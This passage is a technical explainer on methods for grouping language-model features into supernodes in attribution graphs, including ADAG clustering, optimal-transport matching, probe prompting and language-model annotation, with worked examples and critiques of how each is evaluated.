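Random groups are an easy standard to beat, though. In the invented example, both "Texas" and "Southern states" would probably do far better than random features. It is harder to beat another grouping that a reasonable person might choose. If each of the two Southern features could go inside or outside the "Texas" box, the box has four possible versions. Its effect on "Austin" ranges from 3.0 to 4.5, so the claim that it promotes "Austin" holds in all four. Its effect on "Atlanta" ranges from 0 to 1.5, so the claim that it promotes only the Texan capital holds in just one. Researchers could report this range for each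 important arrow, since recalculating the arrows requires no new experiments on the model.

Publishing the full graph lets other people try groupings that the original researcher didn't consider. The web address of the human Dallas graph shows that one feature appears twice and that three nodes have no group, which a picture of the final diagram might not have shown. But few readers will check every diagram this closely.

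None of these safeguards can show that a grouping is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a type of test that partly avoids this problem, in which researchers train a model to have secret knowledge and see whether others can discover it. Several people could group the same graphs from such a model, and we could compare their conclusions with the secret and with one another. The people who trained the model would know what it had learned but not which internal steps it used, so it would be easier to detect a wrong conclusion than a wrong grouping.

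## Can groups be computed from the attributions?

An algorithm that groups features from the numbers in the graph could at least give the same groups every time. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's adjacency matrix (its table of edge weights). They found neither method sufficient, but they give no scores.

A feature's decoder vectors are what it writes to the model. They don't show what makes the feature activate, and they stay the same on every prompt. Grouping by decoder vectors would therefore sort the three "Digital" features the same way whether the task was to form an acronym or to copy the word's capitalisation.

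Edge weights vary with the prompt, but they measure only direct effects, and features in different layers can't have all the same neighbours. Two "Texas" features in layers 4 and 20 would therefore have different rows in the matrix of edge weights even if both helped produce "Austin" in the same way.

*ADAG*, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this by comparing features at the two ends of the graph. It traces a feature's activation back to the prompt's tokens and its effects forward to the candidate next tokens, whatever layer the feature is in. The method works with any kind of feature, but Arora and colleagues tested it on neurons.

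### An attribution profile for each feature

An attribution profile has two parts. The input part measures how much of a feature's activation comes from each token of the prompt, and the output part measures how much the feature adds to the logit of each candidate next token (by default, the five most likely). For a feature with activation $m$, the entries are

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

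where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ when it enters the model, and $y_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. Like an edge weight, an output entry is the feature's activation times its effect per unit. But both parts of the profile also include indirect effects through other features, with attention patterns frozen as before.

Arora and colleagues argue that top examples and directly promoted tokens, the evidence researchers usually use to group features, don't show how a feature depends on distant words or affects later words. They checked 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They also found that the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

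Profiles leave out the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In later layers, most of a neuron's input attribution goes to this token, so the input part of a late neuron's profile describes only the smaller share that goes to actual words.

### Comparing two features

ADAG compares the two parts of the profiles separately. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions of the entries but not on their overall size:

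$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here are invented profiles for three features on the Dallas prompt:

| Feature | Input: "capital" | Input: "state" | Input: "Dallas" | Output: "Austin" | Output: "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

For A and B, the input similarity is $8/(3 \times 3) \approx 0.89$ and the output similarity is $14/(\sqrt{17}\sqrt{13}) \approx 0.94$. ADAG sets any negative similarity to zero and then takes the harmonic mean of the two:

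$$s = \frac{2pq}{p + q} = \frac{2 \times 0.89 \times 0.94}{0.89 + 0.94} \approx 0.91$$

A and C have the same input similarity of 0.89, but C suppresses both of the answers that A promotes, so their output similarity is about −0.54. An ordinary average of the two similarities would be 0.18, which would make A and C slightly similar. ADAG replaces −0.54 with 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0 however well the inputs match.

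The harmonic mean is low when only one part matches. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. So two features count as similar only if they respond to the same words and push towards the same answers.

ADAG repeats this for every prompt in a dataset and averages the results over the prompts where both features remain after pruning. If A and B scored 0.91 on the Dallas prompt and 0.71 on the Oakland prompt, and at least one of them was missing from every other prompt, their overall similarity would be 0.81. Averaging makes the groups less specific to one prompt than a researcher's, but the score for a pair that appears together only once comes from a single prompt. Features that never appear together get a similarity of 0, which would include narrow "during" features active on different prompts.

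### Turning similarities into clusters

The next step is spectral clustering. If $S$ is the table of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each feature's total similarity to the others, the algorithm computes the normalised Laplacian

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

If the features fell into three connected sets with no similarity between sets, exactly three eigenvalues of $L$ would be 0, and their eigenvectors would show which features belonged to which set. Real similarities don't separate features this cleanly, but the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues still tend to place strongly linked features near each other.

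To form $k$ clusters, ADAG uses the first $k$ of these eigenvectors as coordinates for the features. It then applies k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each feature to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. Two features with a similarity of 0 can still share a cluster if both are similar to a third, which could put some of the "during" features back in the same cluster.

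Every feature ends up in exactly one cluster. Human annotators, by contrast, leave most features out.

### Testing the clusters

Arora and colleagues had no agreed standard for a good supernode, so they chose three measures:

- **Size variation** is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. It is high when a few clusters contain most of the features.
- **Opposing pairs** are pairs of features in the same cluster whose output entries all have opposite signs, like A and C.
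- **Silhouette** compares a feature's average distance $a$ from the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ from the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, which is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 when the feature could almost as easily belong to the other cluster.

They tested ADAG and several alternatives on questions about state capitals. Each cell gives the result for 16 clusters, then for 64:

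| Method | Size variation | Opposing pairs | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% | −0.10 / 0.14 |
| ADAG without normalising $L$ | 1.91 / 3.05 | 1.3% / 11.7% | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Both changes | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% | 0.09 / 0.27 |
| k-means on the profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% | −0.06 / 0.02 |

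Running k-means directly on the profiles works badly because the clusters are too uneven in size for a diagram of them to explain much. With 16 clusters, the size variation is 2.97, which is what we would get if one cluster held over three quarters of the features and the others shared the rest equally.

ADAG's good results on the first two measures partly follow from its design. Normalising the Laplacian favours clusters of similar size, and setting negative similarities to zero keeps opposing features apart. So the results show that the algorithm works as designed, but not that its clusters match components of the model.

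The silhouette scores are much less impressive. A score of 0.19 means roughly that a typical feature is 81% as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other one, and a score of 0.07 raises that to 93%. If the model had a few clearly distinct components, and the profiles captured them, we would expect higher scores. The low scores suggest that many features lie between groups, and that a small change in the prompts could move them from one to another. This fits the difficulty of deciding by hand whether a feature for Southern states belongs with Texas.

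Low silhouette scores don't prove that natural boundaries are absent. Silhouette works best for compact clusters, but spectral clustering can also find long, winding ones. An average score can also hide a few well-separated clusters among many poorly separated ones. Putting every feature in a cluster probably lowers the score too, because some features may not belong in any. When Patel and colleagues had a language model group neurons based on their descriptions and let it leave some out, it grouped only 22% of them.

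### Two steps in one cluster

Profiles describe the two ends of a path but not a feature's position along it. Suppose the word "Dallas" drives a Dallas feature, which drives a Texas feature, which promotes "Austin", and neither feature has any other inputs or outputs. Both features would get all their input attribution from "Dallas" and contribute only to "Austin". Their similarity would be 1, so ADAG would probably merge them, and the diagram would no longer show the step from Dallas to Texas.

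Real features have other inputs and outputs, which should make their profiles less alike. But this kind of merger may have happened in Llama. Of the 64 clusters for the capitals questions, only "Dallas Texas" has a label that mentions Texas. Arora and colleagues had separate groups for Dallas and Texas when they grouped the same model's neurons by hand. The label alone doesn't prove that the cluster combines the two groups, but the new diagram shows no step from Dallas to Texas.

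Adding a question about Houston might not help separate the Texas features from the Dallas features. The Texas features would be active on it and the Dallas features probably wouldn't, and a researcher would use that difference to tell them apart. But ADAG averages similarity only over prompts where both features appear, so the Houston prompt wouldn't count toward the similarity between a Texas feature and a Dallas feature. It would affect the result only through each feature's similarity to others.

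Adding the features' direct edges as a third part of the profile might fix this. Arora and colleagues say their method can accept other kinds of information and suggest several, including the effects of steering. Layer or edge information would help separate successive steps, but it could also split up features in different layers that repeat the same signal.

### What happens when a cluster is off

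Arora and colleagues tested the 64 clusters by setting each cluster's neurons to zero. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5%. Zeroing the "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%.

These effects fit the labels and didn't require the large negative factors that researchers often use on hand-made groups. ADAG also found clusters that suppress answers, which a person might leave out of a diagram. Turning off a cluster that suppresses Southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

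Most clusters had little effect, and only one of the 25 listed for the Dallas question changed the top answer. Some of the others have labels about places such as Hawaii and Iowa, presumably because the algorithm formed its clusters from questions about many states at once.

The result for Texas also didn't fully carry over to California. Turning off the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Some of the neurons that identify California may be in other clusters, or the model may have another route to the answer. An algorithm that applies the same rule to every state may not produce equally important groups.

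Arora and colleagues also used the method to find groups of neurons that influence whether a jailbreak prompt gets harmful medical advice from Llama.

### Who writes better labels?

ADAG also uses language models to describe its clusters. To test the descriptions, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that they had already made by hand for the Dallas question. An expert annotator described each group after seeing the same examples as the language model. A second language model then read each description and predicted the group's attribution profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged here over the eight groups:

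| Part of the profile | Human descriptions | Language model descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

For inputs, the human and the language model each did better on four groups. For outputs, the language model did better on seven groups and tied with the human on "say Austin".

But the comparison favours the language model. It wrote 20 descriptions for each part and was scored on its best one, while there is no sign in the results that the human had more than one attempt. Increasing the number of input descriptions from 5 to 20 substantially improved their best scores. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may have interpreted its own wording better than a person's. A fairer test would choose the best description on some prompts and score it on others.

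These scores also apply only to labels for hand-made groups, so they aren't evidence that the automatic clusters are good. Some of those clusters' descriptions are clearly poor. For example, the input description for a cluster about North Carolina begins with "mustacheardownloader".

The short labels aren't entirely consistent either. Cluster 36 is labeled "Los Angeles California" in the steering results but "state tokens" in the list of descriptions. If this is the same cluster, as its number suggests, a reader would expect steering it to affect one question based on the first label, but all of them based on the second. The groups therefore still have to be interpreted after they are computed, and that remains a problem.

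### A larger model and a harder task

ADAG gave a cleaner result on Qwen3 32B, which is about four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen answers the Dallas question with "Austin" almost every time. Turning off a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced that rate to 2.6%, and turning off one labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%.

The second label is misleading because Austin is not Sacramento and does not start with S. Arora and colleagues describe the cluster as broadly about capitals, which fits the steering result much better. The first label combines the city with the answer, so the intermediate step through Texas is again hard to see.

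Addition was harder. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 two-digit problems in Llama, which took about six hours, and formed 256 clusters. Some have a clear pattern. One is active mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. The algorithm was given no information about digits or sums, so these patterns are good evidence that profiles capture some of a task's structure.

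For 18 + 24, however, the top answer stayed 42 when the researchers turned off or doubled any single cluster, and its probability never fell below 70.3%. There were hints of the expected effects, since turning off the cluster for even sums gave the odd answers 41 and 43 probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%.

The model may add numbers through many overlapping routes, so losing any one does little damage. But 256 clusters may also be too many. If several clusters share the job of finding the last digit, turning them off one at a time would underestimate the effect of that step, just as turning off one of two Texas features does. Arora and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by turning off related clusters together, but someone would first have to group the clusters.

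### Comparing where features activate

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead measures similarity by comparing the contexts in a body of text where each feature is most active. It gives more weight to contexts where the feature is more active, then computes the Wasserstein distance between two features, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other. Suppose two features are active in the same two contexts, which are a distance of 1 apart. If one feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2, because 0.2 of the weight has to move a distance of 1.

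Their experiments include versions of the methods that Ameisen and colleagues found insufficient. Cao and colleagues reduced circuits of 50 features to 5 groups and circuits of 200 to 20. A language model described half of each group, then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture that included features from other groups. These are its accuracy scores:

| Basis for grouping | Gemma-2-2B, 50 features | Gemma-2-2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 50 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
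|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Angle between decoder vectors | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Distance between decoder vectors | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Attribution between features | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Attribution does worst in three of the four columns, but this is only weak evidence against ADAG. The attribution method in this test groups features that strongly affect one another, while ADAG groups features with similar causes and effects. The test also gives higher scores to groups whose members have similar meanings. A group of features that play the same role on a prompt but respond to different text could score badly and still be useful for explaining the output.

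Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on sampling error below which a feature's group assignment can't change. Suppose a feature is 0.50 from the centre of its own group and 0.54 from the next nearest centre. The margin is 0.04, so the assignment can't change if sampling error moves the feature's distribution by less than half of that, 0.02. They recommend leaving features with small margins ungrouped or marking them as uncertain. ADAG could adopt a similar rule, and its low silhouette scores suggest it would affect many features.

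### Who chooses the number of clusters?

In both methods, the researchers choose the number of groups. Cao and colleagues fixed it in advance at one group for every ten features, and Arora and colleagues set $k$ by hand, to 64 for capitals and 256 for addition.

The number of clusters largely determines the grain of the explanation. With 64 clusters, many states in the capitals dataset each get a cluster that is mostly their own. With 16, Texas would probably share a cluster with other states, because there would be too few for each state to have its own. The same neurons could then support an explanation in terms of Texas or a region, depending on a setting the researcher chose before seeing either diagram.

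The silhouette score is higher with 64 clusters than with 16, which is some reason to prefer the finer grouping on this task. But two settings aren't enough to show that 64 is the best number, or that a best number exists. A researcher could try many values and look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues of $L$, which would suggest a natural number of clusters. They could also recompute the clusters on different subsets of the prompts and keep only the groups that reappear.

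Steering would be a more direct way to choose the number of clusters. A researcher could start with many small clusters, merge two whenever the merged cluster still predicts the effects of changing its parts, and stop when further merging makes the predictions worse. The number of clusters could then differ between two questions about the same prompt.

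## Can groups be formed from what the features respond to?

A Dallas feature and a Texas feature can look the same in their attribution profiles but can be distinguished with a sentence about Houston, which should activate only the Texas feature.

Two methods group features by what they respond to. In probe prompting, researchers measure how each feature responds to a few new prompts on related subjects. In the other, a language model reads a description of each feature and sorts the features by meaning.

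### Testing features on new prompts

Birardi published the first version of probe prompting in November 2025 and revised it with Paulo in June 2026. The method first keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence in a graph, usually 200 to 700 of them. A language model then picks out the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The same concepts appear in different positions across the probes, while words like "is" and "the" change little. Researchers run the model on each probe and record every feature's activation at every word.

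They then reduce these activations to a few numbers for each feature. One is how often the feature's peak, the word where it is most active, is the same from probe to probe. Another is how often the peak falls on a function word such as "is" or "of" instead of a content word such as "Delaware". A third is sparsity, which shows how concentrated the activation is within a prompt:

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

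For example, one feature in the Wilmington graph has activations of 49.5, 51.1, 27.3, 15.6, 41.1, 24.1 and 43.0 on the seven words of "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". The mean is 36.0, so the sparsity is only 0.30. A feature from another graph has an activation of 8.8 on the last word of "A famous product is the iPhone" and almost none elsewhere, so its sparsity is about 0.83.

Fixed thresholds on these numbers assign each feature one of four roles. The thresholds below come from the 2025 version:

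| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one particular word | Same peak on at least 80% of probes |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | High confidence that the peaks are content words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Say X | Peaks on function words just before X | Function-word peaks on at least half of the probes, in layer 7 or later |

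A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why it helps to use several prompts. On a single prompt, it looks like a detector for the word "is". But on the probes it is also active on "the", and it is most active immediately before the word "capital", so Birardi and Paulo label it "Say (capital)".

Each feature also gets a name. Dictionary and concept features take their names from the content word where they are most active. A "say" feature takes its name from the nearest content word within seven tokens of its peak. The search runs forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". Relationship features take their names from the content word with the highest total activation, as in "(capital) related".

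Features with the same role and the same name become one supernode, so "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" stay separate. A graph usually ends up with 30 to 50 groups, and the whole procedure takes 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU.

The rules are easy to inspect because anyone can see which threshold put a feature in a group. But they depend on details such as the list of function words. When Birardi tried the English version on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the groups made no sense, partly because "de" and "est" weren't on the list. Adding some French function words largely fixed this.

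### Specific names for general features

Probe prompting can also give a general feature a name that is too specific. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with the one for Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. The graphs shared 148 features, and 119 were in the same group in both. Of the 29 that changed groups, 15 moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" and four moved from "Texas" to "California".

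Birardi and Paulo consider these changes appropriate because the names match the new prompt. But a feature that is active on both prompts probably isn't specific to Austin. It may be a "say a capital" feature that gets the name "Say (Austin)" only because Austin is the capital in the Dallas probes. If so, a diagram with that label would show the model selecting Austin at a step where it was only promoting capitals in general.

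Adding a probe about another state would help expose this. If a feature in "Say (Austin)" were just as active before "Sacramento", it would belong in a more general group.

The names are less consistent in other subjects. Among features shared by two graphs about US capitals, 76.6% were in the same group in both and 7.3% were in groups with unrelated meanings. For graphs about books, the figures were 47.5% and 39.7%. Birardi and Paulo think the 39.7% is high partly because their software handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" badly.

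### Are there really four roles?

Birardi and Paulo tested whether the four roles reflect natural divisions among features or only the choice of thresholds. They pooled about 8,000 features from all their graphs and moved each of the four main thresholds up or down by 10%. No move changed the role of more than 1.5% of the features, which means that few features are close to a boundary.

They also ran clustering algorithms on the six measures behind the rules. The best number of clusters varied by algorithm but was always more than four. It was 13 for one and about ten for another, while a third levelled off at eight. The dictionary role in particular seems to combine two populations. Some of its features respond to a single word, while others are early-layer features with less consistent peaks, such as one for Rhode Island that also responds to "is" and "serving".

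When Birardi and Paulo made an algorithm find exactly four clusters, the clusters partly matched their roles, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.51 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match). They describe the roles as "a deliberately coarse-grained labeling of a finer natural manifold", meaning that the features vary more finely than four categories can capture.

The account is unusually open about the grouping's limits, but the algorithms used the same measures as the rules, so some of the agreement was built in. The result also applies only to the four roles, not to the supernodes. Even if "say" features form a natural class, the test can't show whether the features in "Say (Texas)" belong together.

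The first version of the method has a comparison at the level of groups. On the Michael Jordan prompt, Birardi grouped the same nodes in three ways:

| Measure | Probe prompting | Similar activations | Nearby layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that share a peak word | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of responses within a group | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

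Probe prompting scores best on the first two measures, but these are close to the criteria it uses to form groups. Grouping by layer scores best on silhouette for a similar reason, since features in nearby layers are close together by definition. The absolute figures are more informative than these comparisons. Fewer than half of the features in a typical probe-prompting group peak on the same word, so even these groups are quite mixed.

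### Swapping one answer for another

Steering is a more independent test because the rules don't use the features' effects on the output. In their state swaps, Birardi and Paulo suppress one state's groups and amplify another's. Their study also uses three other kinds of prompt, where the answer is the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company behind a product, or the first name of a painting's artist.

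Each prompt has an input (such as the character), an intermediate step (the book) and an answer (the author). These are the percentages of swaps that produced the intended answer:

| Features amplified | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, intermediate and answer groups | 31.4 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 4.4 |
| Intermediate and answer groups only | 43.6 | 66.7 | 34.1 | 1.1 |
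| Best combination and factor for each swap | 72.8 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 18.9 |
| Random features | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Most influential features | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The first two rows use the default factor, and the third uses the same search over combinations and factors as the Dallas test. There are 2,450 swaps for capitals, 132 for products and 90 each for books and paintings.

The score for the matched random features is the best of three draws, and it also involves a search over factors. The other control adds the most influential features on each side until their total influence equals that of the labelled groups. It tests whether the labelled groups work only because they contain influential features.

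For capitals, books and products, the labelled groups did far better than both controls. They had more attempts than the random features, but that can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 77.8% to 0%. The paper's figures for the controls aren't entirely consistent. For capitals, it also gives 4.6% for individual random draws, which can't be right if the best of three draws succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but both figures are far below 72.8%.

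The influence control for products has a similar problem. In that comparison, the labelled groups scored 50.0% instead of 41.7%. The paper lists 132 swaps, but the success counts fit a test of 90, so the comparison probably left some out. For paintings, the control covered only 56 swaps. The labelled groups scored 16.1% on these, and the difference from 7.1% could easily be chance.

The results for books depend heavily on which groups the researchers amplify. Also amplifying the character's features reduced success from 66.7% to 6.7%. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to features for the input representing what the model is reading, so that amplifying them interferes with the answer. If a researcher had merged the character, the book and the author into one supernode, steering would have made the grouping look almost useless.

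Amplifying only the intermediate groups is the best test of a two-step explanation, because success can't come from features that directly represent the answer. The book groups alone produced the right author in 63.3% of swaps, and the author groups alone did so in 10.0%. For capitals, the state groups alone succeeded in 24.1% of swaps and the capital groups in 19.8%. The pattern reversed for products, where the company groups succeeded in 9.1% of swaps and the founder groups in 16.7%.

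Some failures show that a group's label can misdescribe what the group does. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" groups and expected the model to name Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus. Instead, the probability of "Rift", the company's headset, rose to about 55%. They conclude that the "company" groups in this domain represent the product.

Paintings were hardest, probably because the answer is only a first name. "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations besides Monet and Picasso. The paintings graphs also had the highest share of error nodes, at 17%, so more of the computation was unexplained.

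The definition of success is fairly generous too. A swap counts as successful if the model's short continuation contains any content word of the answer with at least three letters, or if the first piece of text it produces is part of the answer. In one successful swap from *La Grande Jatte* to *Water Lilies*, "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6%, still well below "Georges", the original painter's first name. The same rule applies to the controls, so it can't explain the gaps, but the absolute rates may be somewhat too high.

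### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method: they had a language model read descriptions of the features and group them. They used GPT-5 mini for every step and applied the method to graphs of Gemma-2-2B made with single-layer transcoders.

First, the annotating model describes each feature based on five passages that activate it and on lists of the words it promotes and suppresses. A typical description contains a short label, such as "say capital city", and a few details about when the feature is active.

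The grouping has three phases:

1. The annotating model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups, leaving irrelevant features out.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to a group or leaving it out. It can create a new group, but the instructions say that this should be rare.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that seem misplaced.

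In each phase, it also receives the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next words. The instructions include many of the principles researchers use when grouping by hand. For example, features that promote "Texas" must stay separate from features that represent Texas, and features that suppress a word need their own group. The instructions also call for distinctions that explain why Gemma produced one output rather than another. On the Dallas prompt, this could mean merging the neighbouring states but keeping Texas separate.

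The annotating model sorts features by their descriptions. Its input doesn't include where a feature is in the network, which word it is active on or which other features it affects, so the sorting doesn't trace a mechanism.

This makes the method cheap. A heavily pruned graph with up to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about $0.60. At the higher price, annotating the 7,000 graphs people had generated on Neuronpedia by 2025 would cost about $4,200, while annotating them by hand would take a researcher several years.

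### Comparing the groups with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their method with human annotations of 15 graphs. A language model wrote a description of each group, and they used two tests to see how well the description fitted the group's members. In feature detection, a judge model has to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of the group. In text detection, it has to pick out the five of ten passages that activate features in the group.

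| Groups made by | Features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | not applicable | 10% | 50% |

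The language model clearly leads on feature detection, but this test favors its method because the model formed its groups by sorting descriptions, and the judge then had to match descriptions to groups. The human annotators could also use the features' connections and their roles on the prompt, which the descriptions may not mention.

The wrong options in the test probably also favour the larger automatic groupings, because they come from features in the same graph that the annotator left out. Suppose a graph has 20 features about Texas, and a person groups six of them. The other 14 can appear as wrong options, and the judge has no good way to tell them from the members. If the language model groups all 20, none are left to appear as wrong options. The jump from 83.1% to 93.4% when the model grouped every relevant feature may therefore partly reflect an easier test.

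Text detection uses the passages themselves, and on this measure the human and automatic groups are practically tied. Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judge models, and the human groups scored slightly higher than the full automatic ones on text detection with both. The automatic groups are therefore about as easy to describe as the human ones, which is impressive given how little they take to produce, but there is little evidence that they are better.

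### Finding the intermediate step

Patel and colleagues also tested their method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group for the state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, suitable features were present but the annotating model hadn't grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

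This is better evidence than a single Dallas diagram, but the annotating model was given both the question and the likely answers, so it could have inferred that Texas should be involved. The instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, but the model could still have read a vague description as being about Texas. A simple control would be to remove the Texas features from the list and check whether the model still reports a "Texas" group.

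The steering check makes pure invention unlikely, mainly because doubling the intermediate groups made the correct answer more probable. Turning the groups off made it less probable, but this is weaker evidence because turning off random features can also lower an answer's probability, and Patel and colleagues report no comparison with random groups for this test.

The method also works less well on neurons, which are harder to describe. On a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. The neuron graph may have had no Vermont neurons, or it may have had some whose descriptions didn't mention Vermont.

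### Why a clear description isn't enough

A group can be easy to describe even if its members do different things. Suppose two features both have the description "Texas", but one adds 2 to the logit for "Austin" and the other adds nothing to "Austin" and 1.5 to "Houston". The annotating model would naturally group them, and the group would do well on both detection tests. But turning off the second feature wouldn't make "Austin" less likely. The descriptions miss this difference because they only cover what activates the features.

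The descriptions include the words a feature promotes directly, which may sometimes reveal a difference like this. But they omit effects that pass through other features, which are often the ones that matter for features in early and middle layers.

Sorting by meaning can also separate features that do the same job on one prompt but have quite different descriptions. A model that sorted this way would probably leave the mixed "synergy" feature out of the Michael Jordan group, even though it does the same job there as the others.

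The instructions may also hide mechanisms that nobody expected. The annotating model is told to leave out most features for grammar and sentence structure and to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer. This usually makes the diagram easier to read, but a model planning a rhyme may depend on a structural feature, such as one for being near the end of a line. The instructions allow exceptions when structure is central to the prompt, but the annotating model has to recognise that in advance.

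### What happened with arithmetic

Patel and colleagues tested this concern by annotating graphs for about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. Researchers had already found that Haiku uses separate paths for digits and rough size when it adds, so the team knew what a good set of groups might look like.

Their method produced 1,885 groups, and a language model sorted the groups' names into four categories:

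| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Words, digits or symbols in the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

For 114+405 and 60+90, the groups had names such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency". No name described a carrying step, an estimate of size or a lookup of two digits. Patel and colleagues say the names were either too low-level, referring to digits in the question, or too vague, like "numeric context".

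Yet the groups did well on the detection tests, scoring 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection across 20 of these graphs. The feature detection score is higher than the 66.6% for human-made groups on the other prompts, even though almost none of the groups on these graphs described how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

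The problem probably starts with the feature descriptions. If a feature that helps to add 6 and 9 is also active on years and prices in ordinary text, a label based on five passages could easily be "year digits", and better grouping couldn't recover the feature's role in addition from that label.

However, part of the failure may come from the graphs rather than the method. In the two examples that Patel and colleagues show, Gemma predicts only the first digit of the answer, the 5 in 519 and the 1 in 150, whereas the last-digit path in Haiku helped to produce the whole number 95 at once. Predicting the first digit may not require the last digits, so these graphs might not contain a last-digit lookup. We would need an experienced researcher to annotate some of the same graphs to tell how much the language model missed.

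A fairer test of the descriptions would record each feature's activations on a grid of addition problems, as Ameisen and colleagues did, and give the annotating model those results instead of passages about years and prices. This would show whether the model can group arithmetic features when it has the right evidence.

### Searching many graphs

Because annotation takes little effort, researchers can also look for mechanisms in prompts that nobody picked for being interesting. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short extracts from Wikipedia. They kept only extracts where Gemma's top prediction was the real next word and had a probability of at most 80%. GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph on five qualities, including signs of hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues used the ratings to choose ten graphs to examine themselves, and found two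 of them interesting.

In the first, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had groups for rivers and streams, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the association could activate the features without a plan for the rest of the sentence. To test this, a researcher could suppress the river features and see whether the model still wrote "Fork" but followed it with something else.

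The other prompt was about a film and ended with "the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continued with "Animated". Its graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and films in general. This suggests the model represents several possible award categories in parallel.

Two graphs out of 1,000 isn't an estimate of how often interesting mechanisms occur, because the researchers read only ten graphs, which they chose using the ratings. GPT-5.4 also judged the graphs mainly by the names of their groups, so it would probably have missed an unusual way of adding numbers if the groups had names like "plus sign".

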